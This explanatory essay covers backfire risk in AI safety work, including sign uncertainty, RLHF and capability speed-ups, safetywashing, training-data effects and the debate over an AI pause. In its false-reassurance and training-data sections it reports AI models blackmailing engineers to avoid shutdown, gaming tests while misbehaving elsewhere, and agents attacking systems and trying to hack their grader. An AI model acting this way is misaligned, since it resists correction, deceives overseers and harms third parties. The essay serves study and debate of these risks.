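# Backfire risk: the worry that AI safety work makes things worse

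## What backfire risk and sign uncertainty mean

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to find out how their money or careers can help others most, and then act on it. Many of its members rank existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, among their top concerns. They see advanced AI as one of its main sources, and AI safety is the work of reducing that danger through technical research, government policy and public campaigning. People in the field distinguish safety from capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. The two are hard to separate in practice, since a technique that makes a model easier to direct can also make it more useful. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warned that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire.

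Backfire risk is the chance that an effort worsens the problem its backers set out to reduce, or does net harm. Mal Graham's *If wild animal welfare is intractable, everything is intractable* (2025) applies the term to measures to help wild animals, and gives an AI example in which a law that looks like a way to lower AI risk provokes a social reaction that raises it. An effort can also reduce the risk it addresses and still do net harm. For example, a treaty might make AI systems less likely to escape human control but increase the chance of war between great powers by a larger margin.

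Whether an action helps or harms depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. In *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours imagines a first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian. The student seems to help, but a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance now holds back, so the pedestrian isn't treated by an experienced doctor.

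Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an effort's expected effect is positive or negative. The expected effect, or expected value, is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, used the phrase in a 2025 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks AI is probably the most important thing to work on, and sign uncertainty is a main reason he doesn't think it is more important by orders of magnitude.

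### Four claims about harm

People who say AI safety work "could backfire" may mean any of four things, and the weakest does not imply the others.

The weakest claim about backfire risk is that AI safety work could do harm. Hardly anyone disputes this, and a donor learns very little from it, because almost any ambitious project could do harm.

A much stronger claim is that AI safety work can be expected to do more harm than good. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue for it from three assumptions: AI systems will fail sooner or later, a more powerful system does more damage when it fails, and safety measures let systems grow more powerful before they fail. They conclude that if all three hold, safety efforts have negative expected utility, which leaves no uncertainty about the sign.

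Others say only that they do not know the sign, that is, whether the work helps or harms overall. This claim describes what they know, so more research might change it. Further research might also reverse the new conclusion. Graham points out that when an estimate is close to zero, a little new data can flip its sign, so an advocate may endorse an AI policy today and reject it some months later.

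A final view is that the sign is indeterminate, at least on any evidence we can now obtain. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*, doubts that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects precisely enough to call an intervention positive or negative in expectation without making an arbitrary judgement. The philosophical case for this view rests on the concepts of complex cluelessness and unawareness.

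The chance of backfire doesn't by itself determine whether a campaign is expected to help or harm. Suppose a campaign has a 60% chance of cutting catastrophic risk by 1 percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by 1. The expected result is a gain of 0.2 points (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1). If the possible harm is 2 points instead, the expected result is a loss of 0.2 points (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2), even though the chance of backfire is still 40%. The last two rows below give more extreme examples.

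| Chance of helping | Size of gain (points) | Chance of backfire | Size of harm (points) | Expected result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 40% | 1 | +0.2 |
| 60% | 1 | 40% | 2 | −0.2 |
| 95% | 1 | 5% | 20 | −0.05 |
| 30% | 3 | 70% | 1 | +0.2 |

If an effort helps by *b* with probability *p* and harms by *h* with probability *q*, its expected value is *pb* − *qh*, which is positive only when *h*/*b* is smaller than *p*/*q*. At odds of 60 to 40, the expected value is positive as long as the harm is less than one and a half times the benefit. The two probabilities need not add up to 100%, because the effort may have no effect. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, thought it overwhelmingly likely that any given piece of work makes no difference in the end. That brings the expected value closer to zero, but if *p* and *q* shrink in proportion, its sign doesn't change.

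Suppose next that the campaigners know only that the harm would be between 1 and 2 points, so the expected result is between +0.2 and −0.2. Someone who treats every value in the harm range as equally likely gets an average harm of 1.5 points and an expected result of zero. That person does not know the sign, and a little more evidence will make the expected result positive or negative. Someone who thinks the evidence favours no particular way of spreading probability over the range can't narrow the expected result to a single number, so it has no definite sign. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* describes the same problem in global health, where a poverty programme's effects on animals can be so unclear that its expected value ranges from negative to positive.

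The figures people quote in this debate are usually odds of helping, not expected values. Wiblin asked whether a well-defined safety project could now have 60/40 odds or still only 51/49. Karnofsky put the odds at "worse than 51/49" for effects on the whole long-run future, but allowed that 60/40 might be reasonable for someone with a narrower aim. At 51/49, the expected value falls to zero if the possible harm is about 4% larger than the possible benefit.

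Wiblin objected that doubling all AI safety work at once would surely have better than even odds of helping. Karnofsky agreed, because noise falls as the sample grows. The odds do improve with more projects, but more slowly than one might hope. If a thousand independent projects of equal size each had a 51% chance of helping, the chance that they did good in total would be nearly three in four. That calculation depends on the projects being both independent and equal in size. If they share a mistake, or if one of them can do more damage than the rest do good, adding more projects does much less to make a good total outcome likely.

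### Neighbouring terms

The EA Forum's wiki entry *Accidental harm* defines the term as "harm resulting from unforeseen effects of attempts to do good". This is narrower than backfire, because it covers only harm that has happened and that nobody foresaw. A backfire risk exists before any harm occurs and may be known. For example, a laboratory runs a backfire risk if it publishes a safety technique knowing that the technique will also speed up its rivals.

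Downside risk is a broader term than backfire risk. Michael Aird's 2020 LessWrong post *Information hazards and downside risks* uses it roughly for the possibility of a negative effect from something that is good overall, or that people expected or intended to be good. An action can have a downside and still do more good than harm, but it backfires only if its overall effect is negative or it worsens the problem it was meant to address.

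A project that achieves nothing wastes its donors' money and some years of its staff's time, but this is a different complaint from backfire. 80,000 Hours advises people who consult colleagues in their field about a risky project to hold back only if those colleagues think it actively harmful, not if they merely find it "not impactful". The distinction blurs when a useless project takes money or talent that would otherwise have gone to a good one, because the world is then worse off than it would have been without the project.

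The unilateralist's curse explains why harmful projects can go ahead even when the people involved are careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models *N* people who can each launch a project alone. Each estimates the project's value with random error and launches if the estimate is above zero. When the true value is negative and each person has a probability *p* of mistaking it for positive, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%. The chance of a launch is then about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

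Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but the project goes ahead if the most optimistic person thinks it is worth doing. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, for instance by asking what the project would be worth given that everyone else has judged it bad. The same logic covers vetoes, where the most pessimistic member of a group can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle, a point that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses in reply. The curse applies to groups of decision-makers, but a project can also backfire when only one person could have started it.

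### From fragile fields to heavy tails

The worry entered mainstream EA advice in October 2018, when Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel published the article with the medical student example, which 80,000 Hours has since revised. It describes "fragile fields", in which one group's error can set back everyone else. Such fields are new and have no settled reputation, and they give poor feedback, lack expert consensus, involve conflict with other groups or handle sensitive information. 80,000 Hours considers global health relatively safe by these criteria. It considers policy and strategy for transformative AI perhaps the riskiest area it recommends.

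The article names six routes to harm: errors of judgement, damage to a field's reputation, diversion of resources, early choices that become hard to reverse, crowding out better people, and added problems of coordination. Some of the examples are admissions of past mistakes. In its early days, 80,000 Hours took easy publicity for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and it is still associated with the idea despite years of corrections. The article leaves out cases in which people solve a problem and later discover that solving it was bad. That omission matters for AI, as the list below shows.

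Effective altruists already accept that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones, which means the distribution of project impact has a heavy right tail. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue that the usual reasons for believing this also support a heavy left tail, where the worst projects do orders of magnitude more harm than merely bad ones.

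One of their arguments is that people can crowd out others who would do better. Someone who takes on an enormously valuable goal may deter a more competent person who would have reached it, and the loss is then as large as the success would have been. Karnofsky has the same kind of worry about alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), that people could get excited about a promising method that fails and adopt it instead of one that would have worked. A second argument is that a project's effect is the product of many independent factors, and such products spread over a huge range. But a product of positive numbers is never negative, so this yields a left tail of very harmful outcomes only if at least one factor can be negative. That condition seems easy to meet in AI safety, because people disagree about whether faster or slower development is good.

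If the distribution of outcomes has a left tail of harmful projects, a donor cannot treat zero impact as the worst case. The philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion to judge a class of projects by its best member also fails. Kokotajlo and Oprea note that a class can do net harm even when almost every project in it does good, as in the third row of the table above. They also draw the hopeful conclusion that stopping a disastrous project is one of the most valuable things an altruist can do.

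### The 2026 list of ways to do harm

For AI safety in particular, the fullest short inventory is Elias Schmied's *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, which appeared on the EA Forum on 19 June 2026. Schmied includes only the dangers that seem serious to Schmied personally:

- Governance can go wrong in several directions: bad regulation, great-power conflict, political polarisation, and power that ends up either too concentrated or too dispersed. Technical work can push on the same things indirectly.
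- Activism can turn people against the cause.
- A takeover by humans might be worse than a takeover by AI, and much safety work makes the human kind relatively more likely.
- Attempts to control AI systems could make their relations with humans hostile.
- AI systems may matter morally in their own right. That would lower the value of preventing human extinction and raise the possible cost of controlling them.
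- Weak or misleading work could lend companies a false air of responsibility, or reassure people who ought to worry.
- Growth and professionalisation could erode the field's integrity and its standards of reasoning.
- Capabilities externalities, meaning gains in capabilities that result from work done for safety, could bring dangerous AI sooner.

These failures are of two kinds. Polarisation, false reassurance and faster progress would leave AI more dangerous by the standards of the people doing the work. In the items on human takeover and the moral standing of AI systems, the work succeeds but its success may not be good, a possibility that 80,000 Hours had left out. Better execution protects against only the first kind of failure.

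Schmied considers five other worries minor. The first is that caution slows down only the developers who care about safety. Schmied finds this less convincing now that Anthropic has taken the lead and fear of China overtaking the United States has eased somewhat. The second is that stories of AI catastrophe in the training data lead models to behave badly, but later stages of training should mostly override this. The third is that failed predictions of doom might damage the field's credibility, but few safety people now make such predictions with much confidence. The fourth is that the future might contain more bad than good. Schmied does not see this as a separate argument against safety work, because AI would probably spread through the universe with or without humans. The fifth concerns effects on other agents who reason as we do, or on whoever might be running our world as a simulation,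 and Schmied admits to being confused about it.

Readers disputed what the post included. A commenter called titotal added that some people might turn to violence because they believe catastrophe is near, and that AI might take attention from threats that prove more pressing. Jamie Harris pointed to the benefits of AI that safety work could delay or prevent. Schmied answered that delay matters little from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the very long-run future, and conceded that the post should have stated that assumption. So the sign can depend on whose interests count and over what period, even where people agree about the facts. Schmied was undecided about whether more items will turn up, telling a LessWrong reader that people knew of every danger on the list several years ago, but that there are so many possible considerations that a complete list seems unlikely.

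Schmied still puts the chance that AI safety has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", but adds that this is not a properly considered view and that the number would change easily. The estimate covers only whether past work, taken as a whole, has done more good than harm. Schmied doesn't estimate how large the good and the harm are, so even at 60/40 the expected value could be positive or negative, as in the campaign example.

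## How awareness-raising and safety research could speed up dangerous AI

Warning people that AI may soon be powerful enough to be dangerous also draws their attention to how powerful it may soon be. Some will want to regulate it, but others will want to build or fund it, and a few will decide that the safest course is to build it before someone careless does. The worry is that awareness-raising has left less time to make AI safe, because the builders have sped up development more than everyone else who heard the warning has slowed it.

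### Companies that grew out of the warnings

The main evidence is the history of three leading AI companies. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has said that AI safety was a large part of his motivation. OpenAI's founders said safety was a primary reason for starting it in 2015. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not careful enough, and set up their own company in 2021.

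OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has himself linked warnings about AI to its faster development. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early writer on the danger, had done more than anyone to accelerate general AI, by helping DeepMind get funding and by influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran.

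EA money also played a part. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the money. That seems right, since Microsoft invested far more, $1 billion, two years later. Any harm from the grant probably came from making OpenAI more respectable among people who cared about safety, and any good most likely came from the board seat.

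Some people in the field regret all this. *Big Picture AI Safety* covers interviews from March 2023 to February 2024 in which 17 AI safety experts were asked what mistakes the movement had made. Five said it was probably bad that the three companies existed. Daniel Filan compared them to oil companies founded by people worried about climate change. Adam Gleave thought that the movement's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world", and counted the hype it had created among its big mistakes. Jamie Bernardi disagreed about OpenAI, because ChatGPT had made policymakers pay attention. More of the experts complained about too much abstract theory (nine) and insularity (eight). The interviewer warned that the sample was not representative, and nobody from Yudkowsky's institute took part.

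Similar companies would very probably have arisen anyway. Google already had a strong research group of its own, and in 2017 its researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for reasons unconnected with safety. It is harder to say how much later those companies would have appeared. Google held back from scaling up language models while OpenAI committed to it, so the delay could have been a few months or a few years. The three foundings are also connected, since OpenAI was partly a response to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Anthropic was a response to OpenAI. If DeepMind would not have been founded without the early warnings, those warnings may have led to all three companies.

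Critics who work on AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, have a separate complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read either no headlines or five on one topic, which was catastrophic risk, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

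Five headlines are far less exposure than years of news coverage, and survey answers are very different from budget decisions. Still, there is now decent evidence against the distraction claim. The survey doesn't test the claim that warnings draw people into building AI, because that could happen if only a handful of rich or talented people reacted, and a survey of the public would miss them.

### Human feedback as the test case

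Safety research can speed AI up more directly, since methods that make a model do what people want also make it a better product. The most debated example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its initial training, a language model can only continue text in the manner of its training data. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

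This training makes a model's answers less offensive and much more useful. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in how it might go wrong once AI became more capable than the people judging it. He argues that someone had to build the simple version before anyone could study its failures or try the more ambitious methods that depend on it.

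Christiano argues that safety researchers should add little to capabilities by accident, because they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. He says others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more profitable. He adds that holding the method back would have left people underestimating AI for longer and made the change more abrupt when they caught up. His "wild guess" is that his own work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

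Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He credited RLHF with most of that success and estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought training on well-written example conversations would have worked nearly as well as RLHF.

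The gap narrowed once they compared totals. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one side guessed that the world was investing $200–500 billion in AI in 2023, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. One commenter replied that the delay from simply not releasing ChatGPT would be one to four weeks. Habryka's side expected a larger effect, because this money would go to general AI more directly than most and because ChatGPT might have transformed the race between companies. A later commenter offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a natural experiment, since it had apparently been released without RLHF and behaved so erratically that the commenter called it "economically unviable". That would count against Christiano, but it rests on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the system.

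These figures are all estimates, and Christiano was judging his own work. Even so, the two sides were mostly arguing about a few weeks, and whether that matters depends on what the technique achieved.

### How much speed-up a safety technique can afford

Suppose a technique cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, and each month of lost preparation time adds 0.1 points. If the technique brings dangerous AI forward by three months, the two effects cancel out, and any larger speed-up increases the overall risk. A four-week speed-up would add about 0.09 points, for a net reduction of 0.21, while a one-year speed-up would add 1.2 points, for a net increase of 0.9.

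The harm from losing a month is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it probably changes over time. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, so losing a month in 2018, when few people were working on the problem, would do little harm. If that harm were 0.02 points, the same technique's benefit would offset a speed-up of 15 months. If losing a month just before dangerous systems arrive does 0.3 points of harm, the benefit would offset a speed-up of only one month.

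A commenter argued that RLHF research could not have been beneficial under any estimate of its effects. If others would have done it anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they are to blame for speeding up AI. The reply was that most research has an effect only by doing something sooner and differently than others would have, and that a harm still has to be weighed against a benefit. That reply seems right to me as arithmetic, whatever the true figures are.

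### Interpretability, capability tests and "safetywashing"

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, and that understanding can also help people improve it. This has clearly happened at least once. Anthropic researchers had described "induction heads", components that let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used a task based on induction heads to design a faster alternative to the transformer. Tests of dangerous capabilities carry a similar risk, because a demonstration that alarms regulators can also impress investors, and a published test gives developers a target.

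Some researchers have responded by keeping their work secret. Ajeya Cotra said in the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews that she thought this had gone too far at places like Yudkowsky's institute, where people withheld results for fear of helping developers or feeding hype. Work that outsiders don't see gets little criticism, so its quality suffers.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked more systematically whether safety research measures anything distinct from capabilities. They combined 26 chat models' scores on a dozen capability tests into a single capabilities score for each model, using the weighting that best separated the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer.

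| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
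| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get higher scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The more capable models did worse on sycophancy, so improvement there would have to come from something other than scale.

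These correlations do not show that work on TruthfulQA speeds AI up, because bigger models score better on it whatever safety researchers do. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and the figures may differ for current ones. The habit of asking for both safety and capability results has lasted. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models on extra documents about well-behaved AI. After the usual later training, the models chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, against 34% for a comparison model, and their average score on seven capability tests was two to four points lower. A method like that can't speed up dangerous AI by making models more capable, though it might still make them easier to release.

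### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime writer on AI risk, built an argument on that possibility in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Some safety problems, such as a model helping terrorists make bioweapons on request, are "legible" to company leaders and policymakers, who are unlikely to release a system, or allow its release, while those problems look unsolved. Other problems are obscure or fall into a common blind spot, and leaders may go ahead with a release without noticing them.

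Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay release. If release then comes four months sooner, and each month sooner adds 0.1 points of risk as assumed above, the solution must cut risk by more than 0.4 points to reduce risk overall. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or negative expected value, and that making a hidden problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Work on a problem can go from helpful to harmful once leaders understand it.

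The best objection is that leaders don't wait for safety problems to be solved before deploying AI. A commenter recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even with a demonstrated 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. If so, solving a visible problem makes the released system safer without bringing its release forward. Dai replied that the argument then applies to whichever problems do delay release. With that change the argument survives, but it covers less safety work, since much of that work concerns problems that have never delayed a release.

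Dai's readers also questioned the sharp distinction between visible and hidden problems. When leaders partly understand a problem, working on it may be the best way to help them understand the rest. Dai had been uneasy that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, but agreed when a commenter suggested that someone inside the company could make hidden problems clear to its staff.

### False reassurance

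Safety work can also do harm by making a system look safer than it is. Christiano considered the objection that RLHF does this by hiding the symptoms of deeper problems. He answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that companies would hide the same symptoms with cruder fixes if they didn't have it.

Recent experiments show that a good test score can mislead. In one of Anthropic's fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers up to 96% of the time to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on that test. But Anthropic found that training on scenarios close to the test could lower the blackmail rate without improving behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell close to zero this way, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more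 often than later models. Anthropic concedes that its audits cannot yet rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about a fictional shipping charter, then on 8,192 examples of choosing a ship. In those examples, the charter and the pursuit of profit always favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, however, both versions endorsed the charter at about the same rate, so talking to them would not have revealed the change.

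Such results matter more if companies act on their tests, because a misleadingly good score could then let a dangerous model through.

### Stories of dangerous AI in the training data

Language models learn from internet text, which includes much fiction about murderous machines and a growing literature on how AI might deceive its makers. If models learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, the warnings could help cause the behavior they describe. Anthropic gave the idea wide publicity in May 2026 when it traced the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026).

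Anthropic's published experiments suggest something weaker, that the behaviour came mainly from the model's initial training on text and that later safety training failed to remove it. But that text also includes many examples of people lying and making threats, and a model could learn blackmail from those. Anthropic cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of admirable AI. This shows that good examples help, but it doesn't show that stories about bad AI caused the blackmail.

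Tice and colleagues tested the claim directly by training models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then giving each model scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. They had written matching documents to add to the training text for only some of the scenarios. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
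|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary talk about AI seems to make these models behave worse, since removing it from the training text lowered the rate of misaligned choices in both columns. Adding extra stories of misbehaviour, at about 1% of the training text, raised the rate by six points on the matching scenarios and had no effect on the others. After later training, the model trained on these stories made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because training can more easily suppress a behaviour that a model already represents clearly. But when Tice and colleagues added the stories only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm persisted after the later training. The models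 were small and were tested on multiple-choice questions.

Elias Schmied had ranked this worry as minor because he expected later training to mostly override such stories. The shipping experiment suggests the same, since 164 examples undid most of what 190 million tokens had taught. Stories about good AI may be just as easy to override, though. The effect on training data seems a weak reason not to publish warnings, especially as developers can filter the text or add better examples.

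## Whether campaigning for a pause would make things worse

If safety work can speed AI up, an obvious alternative is to campaign to slow it down. A pause is a halt to training more capable AI models, by one company, one country or all of them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop for six months, and thousands of people signed it. That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate about pausing on the EA Forum. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but several argued that a pause would increase the danger.

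The contributors meant different things by a pause. Scott Alexander (2023) sorted their contributions into five positions in *Pause For Thought*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

| Position | What it involves | Who argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop for six months or a little longer | Nobody, though many had signed the letter |
| Surgical pause | The leaders stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead lasts | An anonymous researcher at a major AI company |
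| Regulatory pause | Development stops until a regulator can vet new models | David Manheim, Thomas Larsen |
| Total stop | Nobody trains frontier models, for decades if possible | Rob Bensinger |
| No pause | Development carries on at its current rate | Nora Belrose |

Alexander complained that most contributors posted their case and left. The main exception was the discussion in the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), by the AI researcher Nora Belrose. The essay argued that a pause could be expected to do harm, based on four premises: governments will adopt a flawed pause, safety research needs the newest models, hardware will keep improving during the pause, and work will move to places with laxer rules.

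### Which pause governments would adopt

An ideal pause would be a treaty binding every country able to build powerful AI. Belrose expected a much worse one, limited to one or more Western countries, with loopholes and no restrictions on hardware. If the law defined a frontier model by its size, for instance, companies would build smaller models that were more capable for their size. Other countries would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat, because the economic and military rewards of AI are so large.

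Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause, answered that most treaties do some good even when they fall short. Bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning have worked, and international cooperation has limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons. The nuclear case is the closest to AI, because the chemicals had affordable substitutes and cloning has no obvious military use. But nuclear treaties did more to stop new countries from developing weapons than to restrain the leading powers, and a pause on AI would have to bind the leaders. After the debate, Manheim thought a full moratorium harder to get than before, though still possible.

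Manheim also thought opponents were attacking a kind of pause that few supporters wanted. A commenter on Belrose's post made the same complaint, quoting participants who had themselves warned that a halt by a single company or country would favour the least responsible developers. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't answer Belrose's point, which is about what governments will do with the demand for a pause once campaigners have made it popular.

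Alexander's better answer was that a government can negotiate a treaty and refuse to sign unless enough rivals do. Doubts about China are therefore no reason to avoid talks, unless the talks would create so much momentum that politicians signed a bad deal. In a later dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander mocked an opponent who keeps answering a proposal for a joint US–China pause by objecting to a unilateral one.

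By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is a much smaller step than limiting training, but it makes cooperation look a little less hopeless than Belrose supposed.

### Whether safety research needs the newest models

Belrose argued that people make systems safe by building them, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause in 2023 would have limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose system to study, and Belrose thought their theories from that period had mostly failed and had sometimes misled the field. Daniel Filan objected that some of that early work had anticipated the direction of modern research.

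Even if Belrose is right, the premise supports delaying a pause rather than ruling one out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws that conclusion in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when studying the dangers of AI on the available models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic was competing hard in 2023 and had its own reasons to dislike a pause, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on his motives.

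Belrose had also said that alignment was going well, citing GPT-4's good behavior. Several commenters replied that a model could behave well under observation and still have other goals. Belrose's optimism looks less justified since summer 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

### How large an overhang a pause would create

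An overhang is computing power that accumulates unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards. Belrose assumed that the computing a dollar buys on graphics chips doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar buys 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that this measure improves by about 30% a year for AI chips, which is only slightly slower.

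| Length of pause | Doubling every 2.5 years | Growth of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 1.14 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | 14 times |
| 20 years | 256 times | 190 times |

Cheaper chips alone would therefore make little difference after the six-month pause that the open letter requested, but spending could matter more. Epoch AI estimates that developers increased the computing used to train their largest models four- to fivefold every year until 2024, mostly by buying more chips. If they kept buying at that rate during a one-year pause, they could resume with several times as much computing.

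For this to cause a dangerous jump, several other things have to be true:

- Companies and investors keep paying for chips that nobody may use to train frontier models. They might, since running existing models also takes computing.
- Governments lift the pause all at once. Belrose expected this, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and the pressure to end it would mount.
- More computing quickly produces much more capable AI. Belrose's own case for gradual progress counts against this, because it relies on returns to computing that diminish sharply. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much computing to train as GPT-3, so a sixteenfold gain is less than one step of that size.
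- The sudden jump does more harm than the extra time for safety work does good.

A jump of this kind would also bring AI back towards the level it would have reached without the pause, not beyond it. The harm would come from the speed of the change, which would leave less time to catch mistakes. After the debate, Jeffrey Heninger, then a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no good examples.

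Belrose's comparison has weakened in another way. Belrose argued that a pause would replace gradual progress with sudden progress, but Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026 because it now helps to build its successors. If progress is becoming sudden even without a pause, a pause would sacrifice less gradual progress.

### Rivals abroad and underground

Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories in pausing countries would rent computers abroad and that the least cautious researchers would go to work for foreign companies, perhaps remotely. Governments that had not paused would invest heavily to get ahead. Relations between the two groups would worsen, and the pausing countries might be tempted to attack the others.

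Most participants agreed that a workable pause would need governments to monitor advanced chips and withhold them from countries that refused to join. That would slow a rival without stopping it, so how long a pause could last depends largely on how far behind the rival starts. Alexander illustrated the surgical pause by supposing that China was two years behind, in which case the West could stop for just under two years. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (Krym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying in November 2026 that American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6–12 months, and lead one another by a few months. On those figures, the United States could pause alone for a year at most before losing its lead, and a single company for perhaps a few months.

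Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay was harmful, so he had a reason to stress how close the race is. A commenter on Krym's post thought Chinese companies were starting to fall behind because American companies had made it harder to train on their models' answers. Still, the premise that the race is close looks stronger than Alexander's example made it seem. A close race is a reason not to act alone, but it also makes an agreement with China more valuable.

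### A pause that never ends

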